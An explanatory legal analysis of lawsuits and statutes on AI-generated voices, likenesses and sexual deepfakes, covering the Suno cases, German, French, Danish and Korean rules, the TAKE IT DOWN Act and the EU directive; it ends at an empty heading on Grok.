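Suno's users type a request and receive a song, a written description of it and a cover picture. On 31 August 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, David Lowery of the band Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle sued the company in federal court in Massachusetts, where Suno has its headquarters. Bland (2026), in *Jason Isbell Sues Suno Alleging AI System Is Using Musicians’ Identities*, counts 17 claims under the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico.

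In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the musicians say that none of their claims depends on Suno having reproduced a recording. Their case differs from *Justice v. Suno*, a copyright class action whose plaintiffs allege that the company downloaded their songs from YouTube to train its model, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026). Isbell and the other musicians argue that a performer owns her identity even when a record label owns her recordings.

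The musicians' evidence consists of prompts containing only a name. The prompt "Ed Calle" returned two Suno songs with that title, labeled Latin jazz, with a picture of a saxophone in the shadow of palm trees. Calle plays jazz saxophone and lives in Florida. The prompt "buddy guy" produced a slow electric blues whose singer, the musicians say, had the tone and phrasing of the Chicago guitarist Buddy Guy. They call the name a "retrieval key" for what the model has learned about a person.

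Their most conventional allegation is that Suno encourages paid marketing partners to advertise this ability. Proving it would show that Suno used musicians' names to attract customers, which would make the case much more like James's. The rest of the suit depends on questions that no court has settled.

#### Whose act a prompt is

According to the newsletter *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), Suno argues that a prompt is the user's act. The musicians answer that Suno built the ability to respond to names before any user typed one. They add that a name alone contributes nothing creative, so any resemblance in the song must come from Suno's design and training.

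The musicians' answer works best for the name-only prompts they chose as evidence, and less well for a user who uploads a recording, writes the lyrics and makes twenty versions. Electronic Arts made a related argument in the college football cases, that gamers could alter the avatars, and lost. But those avatars resembled real athletes before any gamer altered them, whereas a Suno song resembles no particular person until the user asks for one. Judge Seeborg's ruling in *Bouck* helps the musicians more, because the scammers' prompts there did not stop Meta from being a creator of the adverts. The same disagreement over who made the output arises in the suits over sexual images from Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

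#### Whether training is a use

The musicians also object to the training itself. They allege that Suno encoded their identities again in each of three model versions between May 2025 and March 2026. This claim may help them meet the time limits for suing. It also suits a class action because Suno's training methods were the same for everyone, whereas whether a song evokes a particular artist has to be decided artist by artist.

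New York courts treat a use as being for trade if it would draw business to the firm, and training on more artists arguably does so by making a model more valuable to subscribers. However, the classic publicity cases concern an identity that the public could recognise in something it saw or heard, and the public never hears a training set. Judge Oetken did not have to decide whether training alone counts because Lovo sold the finished clones. Q'orianka Kilcher's suit over *Avatar*, which a judge has dismissed for now, relied on a similar idea.

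The musicians could avoid this problem by suing under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to obtain a written release before it collects a person's voiceprint, even if no one ever hears the result. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The dispute would then be over whether Suno extracted voiceprints. Suno could argue that its model stores patterns in music and cannot identify anyone by voice. The claim would also do little for musicians who only play instruments, because their recordings don't contain their voices.

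#### Whether a name is shorthand for a style

Suno says that artists' names serve as shorthand for genres. According to The Tokyo Ticker, the company told the court that its system replaces a name with a description of a genre, that its training data has no field for artists' names, and that nobody can own a style. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reports that the company also defends using a name to describe a style as protected speech. Record shops and reviewers have long compared one band's sound to another's, and a rule against that would be hard to defend.

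The musicians claim no ownership "of any genre, style, or musical idea", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. The dispute is therefore about whether the songs evoke a particular person or only a kind of music, and the examples vary a good deal on this point. Latin jazz with a saxophone fits Calle but also many other players, and state statutes protect a name, face or voice rather than a way of playing an instrument. His better argument may be that Suno put his name on the songs. The Buddy Guy example is closer to *Midler*, provided that listeners agree that the voice sounds like his.

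Oetken's opinion helps Suno somewhat here, because he stressed that Lovo had allegedly copied the actors' voices whole, "rather than merely lifting certain attributes of their voices, like tone or pitch". Lehrman's colleagues recognised him on the podcast without anyone naming him. The Suno plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could show that listeners who did not know the prompt also recognised them.

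Suno has said publicly that its filters block prompts with specific artists' names, and the musicians call those filters a pretext. Suno's account could help either side. A system that replaces a name with a genre has to recognise the name, which fits the "retrieval key" theory, but the replacement would also explain why the result sounds like a genre and not like the artist. Only evidence about how the system works can settle this, so it matters whether the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents.

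#### The amended complaint

On 24 November 2026 another 16 acts joined the suit, bringing the total to 20. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) lists The Chicks among them, and The Tokyo Ticker reports that two are artists' estates. The new complaint also covers Suno's v6 model. Suno says it trained v6 only on licensed music, but the musicians claim that the model still imitates artists by name. If they are right, a licence from a record label would answer a copyright claim but not necessarily a publicity claim, since the label may have no right to license the performer's identity.

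The next day the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the amended complaint". The denial was procedural, because the motion attacked a complaint that the new one had replaced. Suno can make the same arguments again, and no judge has yet ruled on any of them.

### The Presley estate's suit

On 6 November 2026 the companies that control Elvis Presley's name, image and music sued Suno in the federal court for Northern California. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that they combined a claim under Tennessee's ELVIS Act with copyright claims and submitted nearly 50 recorded examples. They want damages, an injunction and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. Suno replied that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and screens audio that users upload.

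This suit avoids some of the class action's difficulties. It concerns one of the most recognisable voices in popular music, so a jury could judge the examples by listening to them. The plaintiffs also control both the music and the likeness, so a court could find for them on copyright without deciding what publicity law requires of a developer.

The ELVIS Act's primary-purpose test for tools is a poor basis for a claim against Suno, since most people do not use a music generator to imitate anyone. The act's ban on knowingly making a person's simulated voice available to the public is more promising, but a claim under it would depend on what Suno knew. Presumably the company will cite its filters, and the plaintiffs will cite 50 songs that got past them.

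### Section 230 and state publicity law

The disagreement over the wording of Section 230's intellectual property exception could decide the singer's claim against the video platform. Under that exception, Section 230 does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property".

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of adult photographs sued companies that hosted websites and processed their payments, alleging that the sites had posted stolen pictures of its models. The publisher had acquired the models' publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that state intellectual property laws differ widely in purpose and scope, so if any of them could defeat the immunity, an online service would have to follow the strictest. That would frustrate Congress's aim of protecting services from differing state rules. The court therefore confined the exception to federal intellectual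 property law.

In *Hepp*, the Third Circuit rejected that reading by two votes to one. The newsreader's photograph came from a convenience store's security camera, and one of the adverts promoted a dating service on Facebook. The majority noted that Congress wrote "any law" here but specified federal or state law elsewhere in the same section when it meant only one. It also treated the right of publicity as a form of property, comparable to a trademark. *Hepp* follows the statute's wording more closely, but *CCBill* better serves its purpose, and the Supreme Court has not chosen between them.

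Even the broader reading may not help every plaintiff. In *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre* (2023), a federal judge in New York held that sections 50 and 51 protect privacy rather than property, so a model's claim against online retailers fell outside the exception. Haelan's lawyers had worked around the same feature of New York's law in 1953.

The exception matters to a developer only if Section 230 would otherwise protect it. Lovo would have struggled to argue that someone else supplied the clones, because it made them itself. Suno has a stronger argument, because a court that accepted its argument about prompts might also accept that users, not Suno, create the songs. If so, the Ninth Circuit's rule would bar the ELVIS Act claim of the Presley plaintiffs, who sued in California, but not their federal copyright claims. Isbell and the other musicians would have a better chance in Massachusetts,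 because the First Circuit, in *Universal Communication Systems v. Lycos* (2007), applied the exception to a state trademark claim.

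## Face and voice rights in the European Union and Korea

The singer's claim over the furniture advert would have a different legal basis in Europe and Korea than in the United States. American publicity law treats her voice much like property, which she can license and, in many states, leave to her heirs. Most European countries protect it through a personality right, which she holds as a person and cannot sell outright. Korea's main rule bars a particular kind of unfair business conduct without giving her a right.

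The EU has no single likeness right. Each member state has its own law on faces and voices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, which requires labels on deepfakes, add to those laws across the EU.

### Germany's image and personality rights

Section 22 of the Kunsturhebergesetz (KUG), a German statute of 1907, forbids distributing or publicly displaying a person's picture without that person's consent. For ten years after the person dies, the relatives must consent instead. Section 23 lists exceptions, such as pictures of contemporary history and pictures whose publication serves a higher interest of art, but none applies if publication would harm a legitimate interest of the person shown. The rule protects everyone, famous or not, and applies even to noncommercial publication.

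The KUG does not mention voices. German courts protect them mainly through the general personality right, which the Federal Court of Justice has developed since 1954 from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and personal freedom. This right has no fixed boundary, so a judge must weigh the claimant's interests against the defendant's, including freedom of speech. In 1999, in a suit by Marlene Dietrich's daughter, the Federal Court held that personality rights protect financial interests as well as dignity, and that heirs can claim damages for commercial uses. In 2006 it limited the heirs' financial claims to ten years after death, the same period as in the KUG.

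### A cloned voice before a Berlin court

On 20 August 2025, a Berlin regional court applied the personality right to an AI-generated voice (LG Berlin II, 2025). The claimant dubs the films of a Hollywood star into German, and heise's *Personal rights* identifies the star as Bruce Willis. The defendant ran a video channel with 190,000 subscribers and an online shop that sold items such as "woke zero" T-shirts. He used an AI voice in two videos that mocked the German government and ended each by referring viewers to his shop. After a warning letter, he promised to stop but refused to pay the €2,000 per video that the actor asked for.

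The defendant said he had picked a heroic-sounding voice from those his AI software suggested and had paid for the right to use it. He also argued that viewers would think of the film star rather than the dubbing actor, and that the videos were satire.

The court rejected all of this. It treated an AI imitation like one by a human mimic, citing a 1989 Hamburg decision about the imitation of a dead comedian's voice. It asked whether a significant part of the audience would believe that the actor had spoken the commentary, and some viewers had named him in the comments. The court thought it far-fetched that viewers would believe the star himself was speaking, since everyone knows that he is not German and that actors dub his films. Viewers did not need to know the dubbing actor's name, so the ruling is useful to performers whose voices are better known than their names.

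The defendant's payment to the software company made no difference, because nobody had shown that the actor had allowed the company to make and pass on a copy of his voice. A customer of a voice service therefore bears the risk that the service had no permission. In New York, Judge Oetken made a similar point about Lovo's subscribers.

The court accepted that the videos had satirical content but distinguished them from adverts that make fun of the celebrity they show, because their target was the government. It cited a 2006 case in which the Federal Court had allowed the car rental firm Sixt to joke about the resignation of the finance minister Oskar Lafontaine in an advert with his picture. Here the actor's voice served only to attract viewers and, through them, customers, and the defendant could have mocked the government just as well in another voice. The lack of an AI label also counted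 against the defendant, as did the risk that viewers would think the actor shared his politics.

The court awarded €4,000 for the two videos and €1,155.80 for legal costs. A booking agent had testified that the actor was the most-booked advertising voice in Germany and that his fees for video adverts started at about €1,800 for limited use. The award rests on unjust enrichment, a claim to recover the value of something the defendant took without a right to it. The defendant's use of the voice for business showed that it had value, and he owed that value even if the actor would never have agreed to the job. This helps the singer, who would never have sold her voice to a furniture shop. She also does not have to prove fault, which the Berlin court had to find only for the legal costs.

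The ruling comes from a court of first instance, and the company that made the software was not a defendant. It is clear authority against the user of a clone, but it does not settle what a claimant would have to prove against the developer.

### France's Article 9

Article 9 of the French Civil Code gives everyone the right to respect for their private life and allows judges to order measures such as seizure to prevent or stop an intrusion, in urgent proceedings if necessary. French courts used this article to develop a right over one's image. In 1996, France's highest civil court held that a breach of privacy alone entitles the victim to compensation, though the claimant still has to persuade the judge about the amount.

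Voices get similar protection. In 1975 a Paris court ruled for the actor Claude Piéplu over an advert that imitated his voice. It reasoned that a person can object to an imitation likely to cause confusion or other harm. That test could cover an AI voice clone without a change in the law.

French criminal law separately prohibits spreading AI-generated images or speech of a person without their consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious or the publisher discloses it, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). A label can therefore defeat the criminal charge, but it would be a much weaker defence to a civil claim over the use of the voice. Italy also added criminal provisions on AI-generated content in 2025.

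### Data protection law

Under the GDPR, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and anyone who processes it needs a legal ground under Article 6. The two most relevant are consent and a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the person concerned. The Berlin court briefly considered the GDPR and said it would lead to the same result, because the actor had not consented and the defendant's commercial interest did not outweigh the actor's interests.

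The GDPR matters more to developers than to the users of a finished clone. "Processing" includes collecting and storing recordings, so a claimant can object to training without showing that the public heard the output. The musicians suing Suno in Massachusetts have no such rule. A developer in Europe would probably answer that it has a legitimate interest in training its model. That argument is stronger for a general model trained on thousands of voices than for a service that copies one person's voice.

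Lawyers also disagree about when a voice counts as biometric data, which is subject to stricter rules. *Gutachterliche Ueberpruefung des Gutachtens von Spitit Legal* (Wandtke, 2026), an expert opinion on the website of the German actors' union BFFS, discusses how the GDPR's definition of biometric data applies to the human voice. The definition requires technical processing that allows a person to be uniquely identified, and the strictest rules apply only if identification is the purpose. A voice-cloning company could argue that it produces speech and identifies nobody, as Suno could under the Illinois biometric statute.

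The GDPR also does not protect the dead, and it exempts purely personal or household activity. Victims can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but the EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that they must show actual harm, not just a breach.

### The AI Act's labelling duty

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as material that resembles existing people, objects or events and would falsely appear genuine. The disclosure duty is lighter for works that are plainly satirical, artistic or fictional. The Act as originally passed set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties.

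In the furniture advert, the shop owner has the duty to disclose. The AI Act calls him the "deployer" because he put the system to use, while the company that sold him the voice service is a "provider". If he omits the label, a regulator can fine him, but Article 50 does not entitle the singer to damages. She can still use the missing label to support a civil suit, as the dubbing actor in Berlin did.

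### Denmark's bill

Denmark already restricts adverts like the furniture shop's. Under its Marketing Practices Act, a business that uses someone's picture in marketing without consent breaches good marketing practice. The act applies only to uses with a commercial purpose, which excludes many deepfakes on social media. Culture minister Zenia Stampe found that a photograph from her profile had been turned into a video in which she appeared to speak. She also cited the politician Karsten Hønge, whose identity others had misused in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

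On 8 October 2026 Stampe introduced a bill to amend Denmark's Copyright Act. It would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without their consent. It would protect everyone and give performers and artists additional protection against imitations of their performances. The Seoul lawyer 정 (2026) reports in *목소리에도 주인이 있다* ("A voice has an owner too"), a column on AI and likeness, that whoever publishes an imitation would have to prove consent and that the government aims for the law to take effect in January 2027. Parliament still has to approve the bill. The planned start has already been postponed from 31 March 2026, the date given in the law firm Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, and from 1 July, the date in a later draft.

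#### Removal first

Stampe told reporters that a main aim was "to get the tech giants to take down manipulated content quickly", according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). The bill would do this through the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to deal with notices about illegal content but leaves much of the definition of "illegal" to national law. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that the Danish draft would define unauthorised imitations as illegal, so that a victim could use the Act's existing notice procedure. A notice must explain precisely why the material is illegal. If it allows a careful platform to see the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the platform is deemed to know of the material and must act promptly to keep its exemption from liability.

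The burden of proof matters for the same reason. It is difficult to prove that you never agreed to something. Under the bill, a person could say in her notice that the video shows her without her consent, and the uploader would have to prove that she agreed. A German victim's notice may instead require the platform to weigh her personality right against the uploader's freedom of speech, which makes it easier for the platform to decide that the answer is unclear.

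#### What the earlier draft contained

The Danish government notified the culture ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* to the EU in 2025, a year before it introduced the bill. Section 73a covered imitations of a person's "personal physical characteristics" and protected all natural persons, including foreigners, until 50 years after the year of their death. The draft forbade making an imitation available to the public, so making one and keeping it private, or merely supplying the software, would not have broken the rule.

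That draft gave performers better remedies than everyone else. It added the performers' right, section 65a, to the Copyright Act's rule on compensation for intentional and negligent infringement. It added section 73a only to the rule under which a court can order measures such as removal. An ordinary person could have had an imitation taken down but would have had to rely on other Danish law for compensation. Neither section would have carried a criminal penalty under the Copyright Act, although the Criminal Code already punishes some misuse of another person's identity.

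#### The objections

Section 73a exempted caricature, parody and criticism of people in power, unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously endanger another person's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the October bill as keeping this structure. Justitia, a Danish think tank, warned that Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation", and the culture committee raised the same point with the minister in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*. The concern is reasonable, because good satire often attributes to politicians words they never said. Stampe has conceded that the line will be hard to draw and says the courts will draw it, but platforms will have to make their own decisions long before then, as with NO FAKES in the United States.

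The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz objected to the choice of statute, calling the Danish and Dutch proposals the right idea in the "wrong legal framework". In a written question, the culture committee of the Danish parliament (Folketinget, 2025) asked the minister to explain the apparent paradox that copyright law traditionally helps people share creative work in return for payment, while the bill aims to stop people from sharing imitations. The objection has some practical force because a right in the Copyright Act that lasts 50 years after death looks like an asset for heirs and agencies to manage, whereas a politician in a fake video mainly wants the video removed. Which statute contains the rule matters less to her than whether platforms act on her notice.

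The Netherlands also has a proposal, which began as an initiative of the member of parliament Rosemarijn Dral. It draws on an article published in October 2024, according to Visser (2026) in *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes*. France and Italy have criminal provisions, Germany has case law and Denmark has a copyright bill, so a company that publishes the same video across the EU has to check several different rules.

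### Korea's unfair competition rule

Korean courts protected names and faces before any statute mentioned them, but they were reluctant to treat this protection as a property right. In 2015 the Seoul High Court held that control over the commercial use of one's name was part of the constitutional right to pursue happiness. It saw no need for a separate property right of publicity, according to the Korean law firm Lee & Ko.

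Pressure for a statute came from the music industry. A publisher had sold a magazine-like photo book of the band BTS without permission, and the band's agency, Big Hit Entertainment, won an unfair competition case in Korea's Supreme Court. Lee & Ko, which represented the agency, says the legislature then added a specific rule to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, Article 2(1)(ta), which has been in force since June 2022.

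A claimant under this rule must show that the defendant used a sign that identifies her, such as her name, portrait, voice or signature, without permission. The sign must be widely known in Korea and have economic value. According to Lee & Ko, the defendant must also have used it commercially, in a way that conflicts with fair trading or orderly competition, and must have harmed her economic interests. The rule doesn't cover a deepfake that only humiliates someone, or an advert that uses the face of a person who isn't widely known. Separate criminal statutes deal with sexual deepfakes.

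The rule forbids conduct but does not grant a right, which Asia Business Daily's *Unauthorized Use of Voice and Face for Financial Gain* treats as the main gap in Korean law. A right can have an owner, a duration and rules on inheritance, but a ban on unfair conduct has none of these unless the legislature adds them. It is therefore unclear what a dead performer's family can claim, and the Personal Information Protection Act, Korea's data protection statute, does not cover the dead either. A conduct rule does have one advantage for the industry, since Big Hit could sue in Korea over the harm to its own business, whereas the chewing gum company Haelan needed a new property right before it could sue its rival.

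### The Seoul and Tokyo rulings on voices

On 21 July 2025, the Seoul Central District Court applied Article 2(1)(ta) to synthetic singing (2025KaHap20687, described by 정). A singer who had performed theme songs for cartoons and adverts supplied recordings for AI training. The company that received them made and sold audio data for voice synthesis. The court granted a preliminary injunction against the sale, and the order became final.

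Nobody disputed that the singer had handed over the recordings, so the case depended on what she had consented to. The contract described the supply of training data but did not specify that the resulting voice might sound almost the same as hers or that the company might sell it. The court concluded that consent to training did not include consent to the sale of that voice.

The facts resemble those of the Lovo case. The Korean singer did not need to argue that training itself was wrongful, because the company sold something that sounded like her. The decision applies to the company that built the synthetic voice, a situation the Berlin court did not have to consider. It does not help a performer who never signed a contract and objects only to her recordings being in a training set.

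The court evidently accepted that a singer of cartoon and advertising songs was widely known enough for the rule to apply. If other courts agree, "widely known" may include people whose voices audiences recognise even if few could name them. An injunction was the most useful remedy at that stage because it stopped further sales without the court having to calculate the singer's loss.

Contracts can prevent many of these disputes. 정 advises companies to state what they will make, how closely it may resemble the person, where and for how long they will use it, and whether they will sell it. California's AB 2602 imposes similar requirements, and the NO FAKES bill would too. The Korean court instead reached its result by reading an ordinary contract narrowly.

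Japan has no publicity statute either. Its Supreme Court recognised a right of publicity in 2012, in a suit by the pop duo Pink Lady over photographs in a magazine article about dieting. The duo lost because the court limited the right to uses whose main purpose is to exploit a person's power to attract customers (Mendis, Ducato and Ueno, *Deepfake technology and the law*, 2025). On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court said for the first time that the right can cover a voice. The voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda had sued TikTok's operator over videos with AI imitations of his voice. The court dismissed the claim because the videos were already gone. Its statement about voices therefore did not decide the case, but later claimants can cite it.

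### Enforcement in Korea

Victims in Korea do not have to rely on private lawsuits, because the intellectual property agency has had the power to investigate violations of the publicity rule since 2022. Lawmakers added corrective orders in 2024. In June 2026 the agency set up a council with five large entertainment companies, including HYBE and SM Entertainment, to share information about cases, according to *South Korea launches public-private body to protect artists' publicity rights* (이, 2026).

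The results so far are poor. At a parliamentary audit on 13 October 2026, the lawmaker Song Jae-bong said that only 9 of the 74 cases the agency had shared with entertainment companies had led to an administrative investigation. In 62 cases, or 84 per cent, the agency could not identify anyone to investigate, often because the activity took place abroad. *AI가 훔친 얼굴·목소리, 법적 보호장치는 미비* (이, 2026) explains that the agency often needs user data held by platforms but lacks a sufficient legal basis to demand it, and that it may have to go through a foreign court if the platform is foreign.

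These figures cover known cases involving professional agencies, so they probably understate how hard it is for an individual to find the person responsible. A broader definition of the wrong would probably not have helped in most of the 62 cases. A power to obtain uploaders' details, like the subpoena in the NO FAKES bill, would address the problem more directly. It would not work if the uploader gave false details, and fast removal would then be the only practical remedy.

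The statute protects a person's "portrait" and "voice", but this definition is hard to apply to an AI-made face that copies no photograph yet reminds people of a particular actor. Korea has no specific standard for such cases, and Song asked the agency to set criteria for similarity and recognisability. The government had already appointed ten outside experts in April 2026 to review the whole act, with AI replicas of celebrities among the topics, according to Dyquiangco (2026), in *South Korea launches unfair competition committee to manage IP disputes*.

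### The Korean bills

Korean lawmakers have tried several times to create a full publicity right. One bill lapsed when the 19th National Assembly ended in 2016. In December 2022 the government announced an amendment to the Civil Act that would have given every person, famous or not, a right to use their name, portrait and voice for profit. Holders could have licensed the right and withdrawn the licence for serious reasons, but they could not have transferred the right. Heirs would have kept it for 30 years. Others with a legitimate interest could have used a person's identity within reasonable limits. The government never submitted the amendment to the National Assembly.

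On 5 January 2026 Park Soohyun, a member of the Democratic Party, introduced a separate publicity rights bill. Asia Business Daily's *Park Soohyun Proposes 'Publicity Rights Protection Act' to Curb AI Deepfakes* reports that it would treat the economic value of a person's likeness, name and voice as an independent right lasting for life plus 30 years. News reporting would not require consent. Anyone who distributes an AI replica would have to label it or face a fine of up to 10 million won. A replica that defames the person would count as an infringement. Courts could award up to five times the actual damage for intentional infringement.

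The multiplier would help celebrities most. If a star's endorsement is worth 100 million won, an advertiser that deliberately clones her would risk 500 million won, far more than a licence would cost. If an ordinary person's voice would have earned 300,000 won, the maximum would be 1.5 million won, and few people would sue for that. A fixed minimum, such as the $5,000 in the NO FAKES bill, would give less famous claimants more. A claim under Park's bill would also need an identifiable defendant, which most of the agency's cases lack.

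### The singer and an unknown teacher

Suppose the shop owner had cloned a local teacher's voice from a school video instead of the singer's. The table compares the teacher's legal position with the singer's, and also covers a fake clip of the teacher that doesn't advertise anything.

| Law | The singer in the advert | The teacher in the advert | The teacher in a clip that sells nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
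| Germany, personality right | Injunction and a licence fee | The same if listeners recognise her, with a small fee | Injunction if her interests outweigh the uploader's; money only for a serious infringement |
| France, Article 9 | Court orders and damages | The same, probably with lower damages | Court orders and damages |
| Denmark, under the bill | Removal, besides existing marketing law | Removal, besides existing marketing law | Removal, unless an exception such as satire applies |
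| Korea, Article 2(1)(ta) | Injunction and damages; administrative investigation | No claim | No claim |
| Korea, Civil Act | Damages for infringement of her personality right | The same | The same |

The teacher may have a weak claim to her voice under German law. German courts protect a face if the person's acquaintances can recognise it, but the Berlin court asked whether a significant part of the audience would attribute the voice to the actor. Almost nobody who hears the furniture advert would attribute the voice to her. She could argue that recognition by her pupils and colleagues should be enough, as it would be for a photograph. She has a better claim under the GDPR, because the shop owner used recordings of her for business without a legal ground, and that claim does not depend on her fame. The Danish bill also protects the person imitated whether or not the public knows her.

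In Korea, the teacher has to use Article 750 of the Civil Act, the general fault clause, and Article 751, which allows compensation for mental distress. 정 confirms that ordinary people can claim damages this way when someone uses their name or face without permission. The teacher must prove intent or negligence, which is easy against a shop owner who deliberately cloned her. She cannot use the agency's powers under the unfair competition statute.

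The singer's claim against the shop owner is strong in both systems, and in Korea the Seoul decision supports her if she is widely known there. Her claim against the company that sold him the cloning service is less certain, because the defendant in Seoul had itself sold the synthetic voice as a product, while this company processed recordings for a customer. German law would allow an injunction against someone who contributes to an infringement and neglects a reasonable duty to check. A general voice-cloning service would probably have that duty once she told it about the clone, and it would then have to stop offering her voice but would not necessarily owe her money. The GDPR may go further, because the service itself handled her recordings. The company would presumably reply that it did so only on the shop owner's instructions, and a court would have to decide which of them was responsible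 for the lack of consent.

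## Criminal law and takedown duties for sexual deepfakes

Suppose someone takes the teacher's photograph from her school's website, uses an AI tool to turn it into a nude picture, and posts it under a false name. In many states she has the same right of publicity as a film star, but it does little to help her. California's section 3344 covers advertising and products, and the man who posted the picture isn't selling anything. She can't sue him until she finds out who he is. If she wins, the statutory minimum for damages is $750, and other people may still have copies.

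Some victims have turned to copyright law. A woman who took the original photograph usually owns its copyright and can ask a platform to remove the altered version, so her protection depends on who took the photograph. Legislatures have since made sexual deepfakes a crime in many places and required platforms to remove them, whether or not the victim's face has market value.

### State statutes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

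In 2019 Virginia extended its offence of maliciously sharing nude pictures to fabricated ones. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to coerce, harass or intimidate the victim. The same year, California created a civil claim in section 1708.86 of its Civil Code. Statutory damages now run from $1,500 to $50,000 per violation, and up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), a blog report on a recent suit. Those sums make it worthwhile to sue even for someone who could never have sold her likeness, but she still has to find a defendant.

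The main federal statute is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish online a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the victim did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed, in a public or commercial setting, what the image shows. They must also prove that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime.

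The offence covers only publishing and threatening to publish, so a person who makes a forgery and keeps it does not commit the offence. The act also uses a 2022 statute's definition of an intimate image, which broadly requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct. A fake picture of the teacher in a bikini would normally fall outside that definition, even if she found it humiliating.

The act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. A victim sends a signed notice that identifies the image and states in good faith that its publication was not consensual. The victim does not need to know who posted it. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty does not cover cropped or altered copies, which the victim would have to report separately.

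The act protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, while a platform that leaves the image up risks a penalty. Unlike the NO FAKES bill, the act contains no counter-notice procedure and no penalty for false notices. The exception for matters of public concern applies to the criminal offence but not to the removal rules. A politician could therefore send a notice to remove a genuine picture that a newspaper had good reason to publish, and the platform would have little incentive to refuse.

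Victims cannot sue under the act. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would give them a federal claim over forgeries. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It began doing so on the day of the deadline and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). It also sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, and threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which advises victims whose requests have gone unanswered for 48 hours.

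A removal duty is a weak tool against nudify sites. The FTC told the sites in its letters that it had reason to believe they were "covered platforms", a category that includes sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. But if a site delivers the picture privately to the customer who ordered it, the victim has no published image to identify in a removal notice and may not know the picture exists.

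### Korea's Article 14-2

Korea's criminal law covers earlier stages than the American act. The National Assembly added Article 14-2 to the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes in March 2020, after public anger over the "Nth Room" case, in which abusers coerced women and girls into making sexual images and sold access to them on Telegram. The article punishes anyone who edits or synthesises a person's face, body or voice against their will in a form that may cause sexual desire or shame. It does not require nudity, so a bikini picture could qualify.

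At first prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the material, and viewing it was not an offence. In August 2024 Korean media reported on Telegram groups, many of them organised by school or university, whose members shared fake sexual images of classmates and teachers. Within weeks the National Assembly removed the requirement of intent to distribute and raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing the material from five years to seven. It also made possessing, buying, storing or viewing the material an offence, with up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won.

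Korean police recorded 180 deepfake sex crimes in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024, probably in part because people were more willing to report them after the scandal. Of the 682 suspects police caught in 2024, 548 were teenagers, and Korea does not criminally punish children under 14. Many offenders are classmates of the victim using free tools, with no commercial motive and no money to pay damages, so a publicity claim against them would be useless.

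Since June 2025, Korean police have also been able to use undercover methods in digital sex crime cases with adult victims, which helps when the offender's account is anonymous. A state-funded support centre asks sites to delete images on victims' behalf, and the media regulator can order sites to be blocked. The agency that enforces Korea's publicity rule lacks comparable powers.

### The EU's directive and the AI Act

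Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires every EU member state to criminalise sexual deepfakes. The offence is making or altering material so that a person appears to engage in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison. Authorities must also be able to order the material's removal. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to pass the necessary laws.

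Like the American offence, the directive requires publication. Its wording, "sexually explicit activities", is arguably narrower, because a fake picture of a person simply standing naked may not show any activity. Member states may go further, and some already do. Because the law is a directive, a victim's protection until 2027 still depends on where she lives.

The directive does not regulate the tools used to make deepfakes, and the AI Act's original list of prohibited practices did not cover them. In May 2026, after the Grok episode, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed to add a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

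### Grok in January 2026

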